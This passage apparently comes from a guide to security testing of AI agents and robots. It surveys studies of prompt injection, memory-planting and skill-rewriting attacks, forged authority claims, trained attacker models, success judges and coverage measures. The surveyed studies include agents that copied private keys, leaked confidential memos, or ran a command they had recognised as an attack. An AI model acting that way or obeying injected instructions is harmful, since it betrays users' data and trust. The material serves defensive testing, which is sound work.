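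One of the hard tasks shows how the feedback can help. The agent twice agreed to copy the user's private login keys but failed. Each attempt used a new shell command, and a later one worked. An attentive user might have stopped some of these attacks, but the researchers had let the agent act without asking for approval.

The second case study used OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Its users can add "skills", which combine a script with written instructions, from a public library. The researchers tested ten skills that security scanners had flagged. Only one of the original skills caused harm, whichever of three models ran the assistant. VeriGrey then rewrote each skill, with a limit of 20 runs of the assistant per skill. The rewritten versions worked for all ten skills with Kimi K2.5, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.2. In one case, the agent recognised a likely attack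 but ran the command anyway. This study had no black-box comparison, so the results do not show how much the tool feedback contributed.

### Fixed lists, trained attackers and research agents

A fixed list of attacks takes few resources to run and lets a team compare versions of an agent, but it can go out of date. For example, *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time against GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

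A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, generates new tests automatically. It invents a user task and an attack, then builds the files and working web pages the test needs. The tests target assistants like OpenClaw, which reload instruction files, memory and skills in later sessions. Some tests start with clean files and check whether outside content can plant a harmful instruction in them. Others start with the instruction already planted and check whether the agent acts on it. After 1,500 generated samples, 20.1% of the planting tests and 46.1% of the tests with an instruction already planted had succeeded against OpenClaw. Generation cost no more than $0.10 per success.

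Li and colleagues made a 330-case benchmark from the successful tests. Across four models, OpenClaw failed 65.7% of the planting tests and 69.2% of the tests with an instruction already in place. These rates are high partly because the researchers kept only cases that had worked against OpenClaw running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Comparing them with AgentDojo's 1% therefore overstates the difference.

Developers can also train a model to act as the attacker. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI rewarded for successful attacks, while OpenAI rewarded the defending models for resisting them and finishing their tasks. The training used about as much computing power as the later training stages of a recent GPT-5 model.

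One of its tests closely resembles the dispatcher problem. GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and took customers' messages over Slack. It got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. It forged details to make a message appear to come from a trusted administrator. GPT-Red had a description of the system and a simulation to practise on, which most thieves would lack.

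A third approach is to have an agent investigate why attacks work. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built a research agent that must state a hypothesis, and the evidence that would refute it, before it writes an attack. It keeps an explanation only after at least three confirmations. One explanation it kept was that an agent accepted a claim of ownership in place of proof. The attack required a privileged action with no independent authorisation, and the explanation would have been refuted if the agent had checked ownership. If an attack like this stops working after an update, the tester can look at whether the agent now makes that check.

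The targets were Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, each running three models from other companies. The research agent made 28 to 100 discovery attempts in each setting. With one attack per new case, attacks based on its explanations succeeded in 47.0% of cases on average, compared with 32.8% for the best alternative search method.

Much of that lead may come from a stronger model. The research agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, while the rivals generated their attacks with Qwen-3.7-Max. When Mao and colleagues switched the agent to Qwen for a smaller comparison, it tied the best rival on one benchmark, led by one point on another and led by about 11 on the third. The headline average also includes attacks that a malicious user types directly. On the one benchmark with only injected content, success averaged 25.0% with Claude Code and 20.2% with Codex.

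In the same study, the attacks published with the three benchmarks, all from 2026, did surprisingly well when replayed unchanged. They averaged 37.0%, more than any of the rival search methods, though they had the advantage of being written for those exact cases. A recent fixed list of attacks is still a useful first test, and a tester should check that a resource-intensive search beats it.

### Attackers that settle on a few techniques

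Rewarding an attacker only for success encourages repetition. Suppose it writes 16 messages for one goal and two succeed, both by falsely claiming authority. Training makes similar messages more common in the next batch, so more messages succeed. Other techniques become rarer, including some that might have worked with a little refinement. Wallace and colleagues saw this when they trained an attacker against a single defender. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses encouraged it to vary its attacks.

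In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) measure this narrowing with a catalogue of 34 techniques, divided into 132 finer types. Their attacker, AutoPI, needs no training. It writes one injection for each type, then revises those that fail using a language-model judge's diagnosis. It can also skip the catalogue and repeatedly revise one strong starting attack.

They compared it with two attackers prepared in advance. PIMiner builds a library of strategies, and Climbing the Hill trains a model against increasingly resistant targets. The target was an AgentDojo agent running Qwen3.6-35B, with 949 pairs of user task and harmful goal. The attempts and the pairs broken come from a comparison in which no attacker used more computing power than AutoPI's full search. The technique counts come from a separate comparison, in which PIMiner and Climbing the Hill had 100 attempts per pair:

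| Attacker | Attempts per pair | Pairs broken | Techniques that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's fixed attack | 1 | 10.4% | 5 |
| PIMiner | 32 | 57.3% | 22 |
| Climbing the Hill | 41 | 84.1% | 21 |
| AutoPI, full catalogue | 529 | 42.9% | 31 |
| AutoPI, one starting attack | 601 | 68.2% | 20 |

Climbing the Hill broke the most pairs but used fewer techniques than the attacker that broke half as many. Over 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. A team that tested only with this attacker would learn that its agent is vulnerable but might miss most of the ways to exploit it.

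AutoPI's lead in techniques is less certain than it appears in the table, because AutoPI generates its attacks from the catalogue, which Damianakis and Psounis wrote themselves. With 98 successes from each attacker, AutoPI's full search averaged 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. On a measure of text variety that does not use the catalogue, PIMiner matched or beat AutoPI across all pairs, though AutoPI led on the pairs that the fixed attack had not already broken.

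Claude Haiku 5.5, a newer commercial model, was much harder to attack. AutoPI broke six of 97 pairs, the two prepared attackers broke five each, and the fixed attack broke four. These differences are too small to rank the attackers.

### What happens to diversity during training

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tracked step by step how an attacker's messages became less varied. In each of three runs, an attacker based on Qwen2.5-14B trained against Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model that was also being trained to resist. The attacker wrote eight messages for each of 26 harmful requests, and Tava used numerical representations of the text to measure how much the messages differed in meaning.

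By the end of training, the messages had lost 37% to 39% of their original spread, while first-attempt success against the original defender had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. In two runs, the spread first grew by more than 40% before shrinking. The share of successful attacks that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical rose from 14% early in training to 63% by the end.

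Some of the measured loss comes from length, because the attacks grew longer and long texts tend to score as more alike. Comparing texts of similar length reduced the loss to between 28% and 32%. Tava also ended training after interim results had fallen below the study's threshold, which makes the final figures look more certain than they are. The study covers direct chat requests to small models, not instructions hidden in content, so the percentages may not apply to agents.

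A defence trained on a narrow set of attacks can remain vulnerable to others. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small agent model on injected content from an attacker that had converged on two templates. The average success rate of unseen fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the rate for one unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. A different automated attacker still succeeded in 40.0% of its cases.

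He and colleagues then rewarded the attacker for using unfamiliar strategies as well as for succeeding. Over five phases of training, the success rate of an unseen family of attacks against the resulting defences fell from 50% to 20%. Without the extra reward, it rose from 20% to 25%. The final gap of five points is weak evidence because the runs started from very different levels, but the opposite trends suggest that variety in the attacks helps.

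A low success rate against the attacker used in training mainly shows that the defence has learned to resist that attacker's techniques. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-Red later succeeded in under 4% of attempts against it. That test used scenarios kept out of training, but the same attacker. Wallace and colleagues also include human-written attacks in their evaluation, which is a more independent check. A tester should exclude from training at least one attacker that works differently, and list its successes by technique.

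### A note that should not open the hatch

Suppose the owner of the delivery robot wants to know whether a customer's note can make the dispatcher unlock the hatch for the wrong person. The tester runs a copy of the dispatcher with a simulated hatch and made-up orders. No one with the one-time code is near the robot in any run, so unlocking the hatch is always a failure.

Before starting the search, the tester borrows three checks from AutoRedClaw. The dispatcher must read the note during the delivery, or a safe result won't show that it resisted the note. The hatch must start locked, or every note will appear to succeed. The test must record the hatch's state directly, without relying on the dispatcher's account.

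The tester then tries notes from several broad classes, such as false claims of authority, text that imitates a system message, and requests that present unlocking as part of the delivery. The first results might look like this:

| Note | Tools used, in order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | Read note, plan route, check code, message customer | Hatch stays locked; this is the normal sequence |
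| Claim of authority | Read note, plan route, check code, message customer | Nothing new; discard |
| Unlocking presented as part of the delivery | Read note, plan route, look up order, check code, message customer | New tool, step and sequence; make three variations |
| First variation | Read note, plan route, look up order, message customer | New step and sequence; make two variations |
| Variation of that note | Read note, plan route, look up order, unlock hatch | Hatch opens; save as a vulnerability |

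A tester who saw only the hatch would have counted the first four notes as equal failures. The tool record shows that the fourth note made the dispatcher skip the code check, so that note was worth pursuing. The tester should leave the wording of customer messages out of the record, or a single changed word would make a sequence look new.

The model may respond differently each time, so the tester repeats the successful note on fresh copies of the system to estimate how often it works. A thief can't see the tool record, so the tester also repeats the search using only the robot's replies as feedback and at most 20 orders.

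Mao and colleagues' format is useful for reporting the fault. The explanation is that the dispatcher accepts a stranger's request as permission. The enabling condition is that the unlock tool works without a valid code. The explanation would be refuted if the dispatcher checked the code despite the note. The fault could therefore be repaired outside the language model, by having the unlock service itself check the code and the customer's position.

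The tester calls that service directly with missing codes, expired codes and codes from other orders, because rewriting more notes would not test it properly. They also restart the note search with the new goal of getting the dispatcher to send the code to someone else, which would defeat the repair. They run ordinary deliveries through the same tests to make sure the robot doesn't simply refuse every customer.

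If the dispatcher saves notes in memory, the tester also has to try attacks that span two deliveries. One test checks whether a stranger's note can leave a false permission in memory. Another starts with a false permission already there and checks whether it gets the hatch opened. The tester then runs both stages together, because the false permissions a note can plant may not be the kind that later get the hatch opened.

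## Deciding whether an attack succeeded and how serious it is

In the hatch test, the tester could check a simulated lock after every run. Many other harms leave less obvious evidence, and a search may require judging thousands of runs. A poor rule for judging success can fill a report with harmless findings or miss a dangerous one, and it distorts every success rate the tester publishes.

### Choosing an oracle

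| Oracle | Evidence it uses | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Crash detector | The program stops, or a checking tool reports a memory error | Misses harmful decisions in software that keeps running; counts crashes in the test's own substitute code |
| Physical or traffic rule | Positions, speeds, distances, signals | Uses a badly chosen threshold; blames the vehicle for an unavoidable collision |
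| Change in the environment | A lock, payment, file or sent message | Misses effects in places it does not check |
| Human judge | A transcript or video | Tires, disagrees with other judges, costs too much for thousands of runs |
| Model judge | A transcript, sometimes with logs | Reacts to wording and style; may obey instructions in the text it is judging |

Crash detectors, rules and environment checks always give the same result on the same evidence, so a tester should use them wherever they can detect the harm. People and models are needed when the harm depends on meaning, such as whether a message reveals that a customer is away from home.

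An environment check works only if the agent's actions can change the environment. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes MedAgentBench, a simulated medical records system. When an agent tries to change a record, the system checks only the format of the request, then reports success without changing the record. The grader scores the agent's message. The designers documented this simplification, but a security tester who reused the system could not tell whether an attack had altered a patient's record.

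*EvoRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with a user's files, counts an attack as successful only when evidence confirms its effect. When a tool's output does not show the effect, the benchmark uses the operating system's record of programs and network connections.

A model judge should have something specific to look for. In *AgentRedBench* (2026), each scenario includes a written description of an observable sign of success, such as an email to a particular address, and the judge receives this description verbatim. A second description covers the user's ordinary task, so an agent that refuses everything does not get a perfect result.

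### Why an agent's reply is not proof

An agent's reply can describe an action that never happens or leave out harm the agent causes, so Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GreyZone*, judged attacks by their effects. They set up ten open-source agent applications, including a coding agent, a trading agent and a banking assistant, and wrote 46 attack scenarios. Each scenario specifies the starting state, a security policy, the violation the attacker wants and the parts of the application they may use. Each scenario also has its own oracle, a program that inspects records such as payments and sent messages using access the attacker does not have.

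In one banking run, a note on an invoice led the assistant to choose the attacker as the payee instead of the real supplier. The assistant then asked the user to confirm, and the run ended without a payment. A judge who read only the conversation might have called the attack a success. The oracle checked for a new payment from the user's account and found none.

That verdict was correct, but the bank would still want to know about the run. The test had no user to answer the assistant's question, so the attack could succeed only if the assistant skipped the confirmation, but a hurried customer might have confirmed the payment. A tester should report such near misses separately from successes.

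An oracle can also wrongly record a failed attack if it stops at the first refusal. On an office platform, an agent repeatedly refused to give an ordinary employee a confidential memo about a takeover. The attacker then claimed that the project lead had approved the request. The agent accepted this claim, got the details from a second agent and posted them to the group.

Environment checks also have gaps. In a third case, a coding agent refused to reveal a secret key but posted part of the key's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. The oracle searched for the key itself, so it recorded no disclosure.

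Zhou and colleagues used the scenarios to compare four automated attack services. Each service tried each scenario three times, for 552 valid runs. Each run started from a clean copy of the application. Attackers could send up to ten chat messages or plant one piece of content for the agent to read.

| Service | Successful runs out of 138 | Success rate | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
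| PyRIT | 35 | 25.4% | 15 |
| Dreadnode | 35 | 25.4% | 15 |
| Promptfoo | 35 | 25.4% | 14 |
| DeepTeam | 29 | 21.0% | 12 |

PyRIT, Dreadnode and Promptfoo each succeeded in 35 runs, but the harm differed. A run counted as a success even if the agent revealed only some of the protected facts. PyRIT achieved the full objective in 29 runs, Dreadnode in 27 and Promptfoo in 25.

Together, the services succeeded in 18 scenarios. They failed in all 14 scenarios involving the banking assistant, the smart home and a server-management agent, including one where the attacker's goal was to unlock a door. This is only weak evidence that those agents are secure, since a more persistent attacker might have succeeded. The researchers recorded the services' own verdicts separately but did not report how often those verdicts differed from the oracles'.

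### When most reported successes are false

Even a judge that catches nearly every real success can be wrong most of the time when it reports one. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 notes to the invented dispatcher and 5% of them truly succeed. The judge catches 90% of the successes but also flags 30% of the failures:

- Of the 50 real successes, it flags 45.
- Of the 950 failures, it flags 285.
- Of its 330 positive verdicts, only 45 are right, or about 14%.

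If the judge flagged only 1% of the failures, it would raise about ten false alarms, and about 83% of its positive verdicts would be right. If it still flagged 30% of the failures, only 15% of its positive verdicts would be right, even if it caught every real success. When real successes are rare, reducing false alarms makes positive verdicts far more reliable than catching the last few successes does.

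In general, if p is the share of attempts that truly succeed, t the share of successes the judge catches and f the share of failures it wrongly flags, then

share of positive verdicts that are right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) give the 90% and 30% in *Agentic Security* as rough figures for simple judges that look for telltale phrases. Their own test tool reported many successful attacks, but most turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful request.

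A second judge could check every positive verdict. If it confirms 85% of the real successes and 10% of the failures, about 38 real successes and 29 false alarms remain, so 57% of the remaining positive verdicts are right. The second judge also discards about seven real successes. The calculation assumes that the two judges make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both are the same model with different instructions. For the invented robot, the lock's record would be a better second check than another model.

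Some runs can't be scored, for example because the model's provider blocked the response. Many tools record these runs as failed attacks. Noumi and colleagues argue that this makes a system look safer than it is, because providers are more likely to block a response when the attack is working. The tester should count such runs separately. If 10 of 100 attempts succeed and 20 can't be scored, the success rate is between 10% and 30%.

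### Checking model judges against people

An automated judge that agrees with people on ordinary text may do much worse on text produced under attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a test of this on four open-weight chat models. An automated judge selected outputs it considered harmful. People then rated 6,642 of them and considered only 1,437 harmful, or 22%. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups, but its other figures fit these counts.) Four other model judges, tested on an equal mix of harmful and harmless outputs, did only slightly better than chance on average.

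These were hard cases, because a judge had already flagged every one. The judges would score better on a sample that included plain refusals. The study also can't show how many harmful outputs the first judge missed, since nobody rated the outputs it had passed as safe.

False alarms matter most when an attacker tries many times and keeps the best result. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attacks as successes, 100 failed attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. An automated search could therefore report a vulnerability in an agent that resisted every attack. The tester should replay each reported success and have a person check a random sample of the verdicts, including some negative ones.

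### When two success rates can be compared

An attack success rate is an estimate, and two estimates can be compared only if they measure the same thing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, January 2026) examines published comparisons of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a chatbot comply with a harmful request. Its analysis implies that testers need to keep four things the same when they compare success rates.

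A high attack success rate on a set of requests is little evidence about safety if many of those requests are not clearly harmful. One widely used set of 160 requests labelled harmful includes a question about using adult dating apps. The researchers judged that answering would clearly break the provider's policy for only one of the set's ten requests about political activities.

Both systems should face the same kinds of attack, from attackers with the same knowledge and the same limits, including the number of attempts, because an attacker who gets 100 tries will usually look stronger than one who gets ten.

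**Success rates depend on how runs are combined.** One paper reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for an older one, but the new method generated 392 responses to each request and chose the most promising, while the older method had only one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sent a model 160 requests without any jailbreak, 50 times each, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% on the same model in an earlier study, although that study used a different judge.

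**The judge's accuracy.** Using the same judge on two systems doesn't make their measured success rates comparable if it makes different mistakes on each. With the symbols used above, the average measured rate is pt + (1 − p)f. Suppose attacks truly succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, it correctly flags 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, so the measured rate is 46%. On the second, it correctly flags 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, so the measured rate is 60%. The judge's errors account for the whole 14-point difference, which makes the second system look much weaker than the first.

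If the tester knows the judge's error rates, they can work backwards:

p = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

For the 1,000 notes, this gives an estimated success rate of (33% − 30%) / (90% − 30%) = 5%. But the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the judge's measured error rates. If the judge flagged 28% of failures instead of 30%, the same measured rate would mean that about 8% of the notes had succeeded. Measuring the error rates takes many human-checked examples from each system.

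These conditions also rule out some comparisons. The gap between VeriGrey's 70.7% on AgentDojo and the 25.4% in GreyZone does not show which attacker is better, because the first figure is the share of harmful tasks achieved at least once during a search and the second is the share of individual runs that succeeded.

### Repeating the same attack

The same attack on a language-model agent can fail in one run and succeed in the next. If an attack succeeds with probability p in each independent run, the chance of at least one success in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs, and raising that chance to 90% takes 22 runs. GreyZone used three runs for each service and scenario, which gives only a 27% chance of seeing such an attack succeed.

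In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) measured how much results vary between runs. Four language models each attacked the same deliberately vulnerable server 100 times, with the same instructions and at most 25 steps per run. The server had three weaknesses: a web shop with a database flaw, a login with a weak password, and an open file server. A run counted as a full success if the model exploited all three.

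| Model | Full successes in 100 runs | Most common reason for falling short |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | Gave up early (8 runs) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | The provider's servers were overloaded (39 runs) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | Ran out of steps (23 runs) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | Declared the job finished too soon (52 runs) |

Qwen completed the attack a quarter of the time, so a team that ran it once would most likely have concluded that it could not. These models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current attackers, but the variation is a reason to distrust single runs.

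The Claude result shows how a fault in the test can look like a property of the model. Erdem's software recorded the provider's overload errors as refusals, so an early draft reported that Claude refused 42% of the time. The full logs contained no refusals by the model. The errors also meant the runs were not independent. Claude exploited the web shop in 84% of its first 50 runs but only 54% of the last 50, as the overload got worse.

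Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each pairing of model and target. With 30 runs, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so the tester can detect only large differences. With 100 runs, the margin is about 10 points. To compare two versions of the invented dispatcher, the tester should alternate between them so that a temporary problem with the provider's servers affects both.

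### Merging duplicate findings

Forty notes that open the hatch may all expose the same fault, just as many arrangements of boxes can. Testers usually start sorting crashes by grouping reports whose stack traces show the same functions, and they can group the notes by the missing check that let the hatch open.

The tester can test the grouping with a trial repair, adding the missing check to a copy of the robot and replaying all forty notes. The notes that stop working probably share a cause, and the rest need a different repair. The trial repair must be narrow, because if it blocked every unlock command, all forty notes would fail and separate faults would look like one. The tester should therefore confirm that the copy can still complete ordinary deliveries.

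Some attacks need two weaknesses at once, so fixing either one would stop them. The report should link these attacks to both weaknesses. The tester should also keep all notes for retesting.

### Scoring severity

Security teams commonly rate a vulnerability from 0 to 10 with CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The basic score combines how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw with its effect on confidentiality, integrity (whether data and actions stay correct) and availability. Version 3.1 has a simple formula. For a flaw that seriously affects one of these three properties and does not spread to other systems, the score is

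6.42 × 0.56 + 8.22 × access × complexity × privileges × user involvement

rounded up to one decimal place. The four factors have fixed values that are higher when the attack is easier. For the note that opens the invented robot's hatch, they are 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, which gives 7.5. Three of the robot's possible faults would score as follows:

| Finding | Access needed | Complexity | Property affected | Score |
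|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note opens the hatch for a stranger | Remote | Low | Integrity | 7.5 |
| Forged satellite signal sends the robot onto a closed road | Nearby | High | Integrity | 5.3 |
| Boxes beside the pavement stop the robot | Physical | Low | Availability | 4.6 |

The stolen parcel scores higher than the robot on the road, although only the second is likely to lead to an injury. The basic score does not measure physical injury, and it treats both as a serious loss of integrity. The access categories also fit poorly, because "physical" normally means touching the device, and the saboteur never touches the robot. The scores also depend on the tester's judgement. For example, the note's score would fall to 6.5 if the tester counted a customer account as a privilege.

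In 2018, robot security researchers proposed a variant of CVSS called the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS). It adds a rating for harm to people or the surroundings, distinguishes more kinds of physical and network access, and accounts for the vulnerability's age. CVSS version 4.0, released in 2023, also lets analysts record safety effects. Some of these ratings change the score, but only when the analyst adjusts the score for a particular installation.

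Neither system measures how often an attack works or how many attempts the attacker can make, so the tester should report the score with the individual ratings used to calculate it, the success rate per attempt, and the worst physical outcome seen in a test. The robot's owner could then decide to repair the satellite fault first despite its lower score.

### Retesting after a repair

The tester should first replay the old attack on the old version. If it no longer works there, something in the test has changed, and the attack's failure on the repaired version wouldn't show that the repair worked. The tester then runs the attack on the repaired version enough times that it would probably succeed at least once if the repair had done nothing. For example, if a note used to open the hatch in 10% of runs and the repair had no effect, the hatch would still stay shut for 22 runs in a row about 10%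 of the time. With 44 runs, that chance falls to about 1%.

Replaying old attacks can't show whether a slightly different attack would get round the repair. A developer might block the exact phrase in the bug report and leave the unlock service unchanged. The tester should run a new search against the repaired version, with the same budget as the first and knowledge of what changed. They should also include a different kind of attacker. The small agent model that He and colleagues trained against one attacker became better at resisting most unseen attacks but worse at resisting one family.

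A repair can also damage ordinary work. In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) repair chat models after automated attacks, then test the repaired models on separate sets of safety questions, on harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse, and on general ability. The ordinary deliveries in the invented robot's retest should likewise include unusual but honest notes, such as "my neighbour has the code and will collect it". If the repaired robot leaves those customers without their parcels, the operator may be tempted to switch off the new check.

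## Measuring how much of the system was tested

The robot's owner cannot judge from a list of confirmed faults how much of the system the tests reached, so testers also report coverage, the share of a defined set of things that the tests exercised. The percentage means little unless the tester also states what the set contains. If the robot has ten known entry points and the tester tried eight, coverage is 80%. If the tester then discovers ten more, coverage drops to 40%, although the tests are the same.

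The tester also has to decide what it takes to cover an item. One photograph might be enough to count the camera, or the tester might require measurements at several distances and in several kinds of light. Testers of decision pipelines use at least seven kinds of set:

| Set to cover | What counts as covered | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| Code branches | A condition in the program came out both true and false | Wrong decisions by code that ran; checks that nobody wrote |
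| Protocol states | Messages brought the software into each state | Unusual values, timing, longer sequences |
| Combinations of conditions | A test included each pair or trio, such as rain and darkness | Faults that need more conditions at once; conditions not on the list |
| Neuron activations | An input activated each neuron | Whether the network's output was right |
| Physical situations | The vehicle met each kind of surroundings | Any difference that the description leaves out |
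| Tool sequences | The agent used each tool or each order of tools | Harmful use of a permitted tool |
| Threat catalogue entries | The tester tried each listed attack | Unlisted attacks; stronger versions of listed ones |

### Code, messages and conditions

Suppose the robot's unlock service opens the hatch if the code is valid and the customer is within two metres. Branch coverage requires only one test where the hatch opens and one where it stays shut. If the second test uses an invalid code, a service that never checks the distance would pass both. Aviation engineers use a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage, which also requires a test where the distance alone keeps the hatch shut.

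NIST describes this as the key method for testing life-critical flight software, but considers such methods harder to apply to autonomous systems because these systems have a vast range of possible inputs. Learned detectors add another difficulty because a neural network typically runs the same lines of code for every image, so one photograph could cover almost all of them. Standard code coverage also fits poorly with the signal-flow diagrams that engineers use to design many controllers, so *Signal Feature Coverage and Testing for CPS Dataflow Models* (Bartocci, Mariani and colleagues, 2025) measures coverage of signal features instead.

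Protocol coverage counts the states that messages can bring about. The unlock service might have four: locked, code accepted, open and order cancelled. A tester could visit all four without ever trying to open the hatch after entering a code and then cancelling the order. Counting the transitions between states is stricter, but tests that cover every transition could still miss the PX4 faults that depended on two messages arriving at a particular moment.

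Condition coverage measures how much of the variation in operating conditions was tested. According to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026), testers usually count each factor separately or combine two or three at a time. Suppose the tester varies six conditions for the robot (light, weather, pavement width, pedestrians, speed and load) and gives each three values. There are 729 full combinations but only 135 pairs of values, and 12 well-chosen deliveries can cover every pair. There are also 540 trios, and each delivery contains 20 of them, so the same 12 deliveries cover at most 240. The tester could therefore truthfully report 100% coverage of pairs or at most 44% coverage of trios. If the robot fails only when snow, darkness and a narrow pavement occur together, all 12 deliveries might miss the fault.

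### The case for and against neuron coverage

Neuron coverage, an equivalent of code coverage for neural networks, is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold. *DeepXplore* (2017) compares the two measures on ten random inputs per network and concludes that neuron coverage is a significantly better guide to how thorough the tests are. Neuron coverage also varies much more than code coverage between networks and test sets. A standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. A set of test files for a malware detector activated 100%, but this does not guarantee that the detector would recognise new malware.

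Later researchers divided each neuron's range of values into sections and counted those too, or measured how unusual an input was compared with the training data. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives its main finding in its title. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compares the coverage of many groups of test inputs with the number of faults each group revealed. One measure of unusualness correlated positively with faults in only three of 30 configurations on two networks. The paper concludes that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection.

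A search guided by coverage, which looks for new activations, may still find some failures that a stronger method misses. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) found in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* that these searches were less effective than searches that followed the network's gradients. But retraining the network with the gradient method did not repair the defects that the coverage method had found.

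Neelofar and Aleti (2023) also point out in *Towards Reliable AI* that measuring neuron coverage requires access to the network's internals, which the supplier of a bought-in detector may refuse to give. According to *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), the measure is specific to one implementation and can't show whether the tests included all the important scenes. If the robot's maker replaced the detector, neuron coverage could change even if the street scenes in the tests stayed the same. A tester can use new activations to help choose inputs, but high coverage is weak evidence that few faults remain.

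### Where a racing car crashes

Sheikhi, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Coverage-Guided Fuzz Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems*, measured coverage in the physical world instead. Their tool, CPSFuzz, changes the speeds of simulated racing cars to make them crash, and favours crashes in new places. Each crash has a position y on the track, from 0 at the start to 100 at the finish. The score is

S = ∫₀¹⁰⁰ maxᵢ N(b; yᵢ, σ²) db

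N is a bell curve centred on a crash, σ is its width, and b is the position along the track. At each position, only the highest curve counts toward the score. Two crashes at positions 20 and 60 give a score of almost 2. A third at 25 raises it only to 2.595, because its curve overlaps the one at 20.

That example fits a width of 3. The researchers used a width of 1 in the racing tests. At that width, the third crash would have added about 0.99. The width determines how far apart two crashes must be to count as different. The researchers report that other widths changed the scores but not the ranking of the tools.

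They gave each tool a million simulated frames, or nearly three hours of driving, and took the median of five runs:

| Tool | Test cases | Share that caused a crash | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPSFuzz | 361 | 47.48% | 21.06 |
| Random inputs | 499 | 84.36% | 16.34 |
| Hypothesis | 562 | 89.50% | 13.54 |
| Atheris | 635 | 44.09% | 3.28 |

Hypothesis, which searches for inputs that break a stated rule, caused the most crashes, but many were in the same places. Atheris, which is guided by code coverage, found crashes only on the first 15% of the track. With a width of 1, crashes along the whole track would score about 39.9, so CPSFuzz reached roughly 53% of that maximum. The true maximum could be lower, because cars may be unable to crash at some points on the track.

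CPSFuzz had an advantage because it searches for the quantity that the score measures. It also came first on an older measure that groups nearby crashes, with 12 groups and isolated crashes, followed by Hypothesis with eight, random inputs with four and Atheris with one. Random inputs had ranked above Hypothesis on the score.

The score is seriously limited as a measure of testing because it counts only where cars crashed, not where they drove safely. A car that never crashed would score zero after a million tests, the same as an untested car.

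### PhysCov and other measures of surroundings

*PhysCov* (Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum, 2023) also counts safe runs. It uses the vehicle's sensor readings to work out which parts of the surroundings the vehicle could physically reach from its current speed and direction. It discards everything else and describes the remaining region with a simple geometric shape. Tests with the same shape count as one situation, while a new shape raises coverage. For the invented robot, a bin just ahead would affect the shape, while a wall far beyond its reach would be ignored.

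The researchers tried the measure on two driving systems in two simulators and found a high positive correlation between coverage and the number of crashes the tests revealed. This is more encouraging than the neuron results, although running more tests tends to raise both coverage and the number of crashes. The tester can choose a more detailed shape, but this takes more computation and changes how many situations there are to cover. Because *PhysCov* uses geometry, it might treat a child and a bollard in the same place as the same situation, even though the child could step into the robot's path.

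Other measures add some of the missing detail. *S3C* (2024) describes scenes by their meaning as well as their layout. *Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) proposed counting the situations an autonomous robot meets. *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) uses such counts to generate situations that earlier tests missed. But it defines a situation as the arrangement at the start of a run, so it would not distinguish a pedestrian who waits from one who walks out a second later. Many of these measures are hard to transfer between platforms. *SCOUT* (2025) attributes this to their reliance on details of a particular simulator or on an explicit model of the surroundings.

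### Agents, tools, restrictions and delegations

An agent can call its tools in endless orders, so the new tool sequences that guide VeriGrey's search have no natural total. In May 2026, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, took the total from the system's design instead. They treat a group of language-model agents as a graph and derive four kinds of obligation, meaning things that the tests must show:

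- **Agents.** Every agent that a user's request can reach takes part in at least one test.
- **Allowed tools.** Every agent uses each tool it may use.
- **Restricted tools.** The tests produce explicit evidence about every tool that an agent must not use, such as a refusal or a blocked call.
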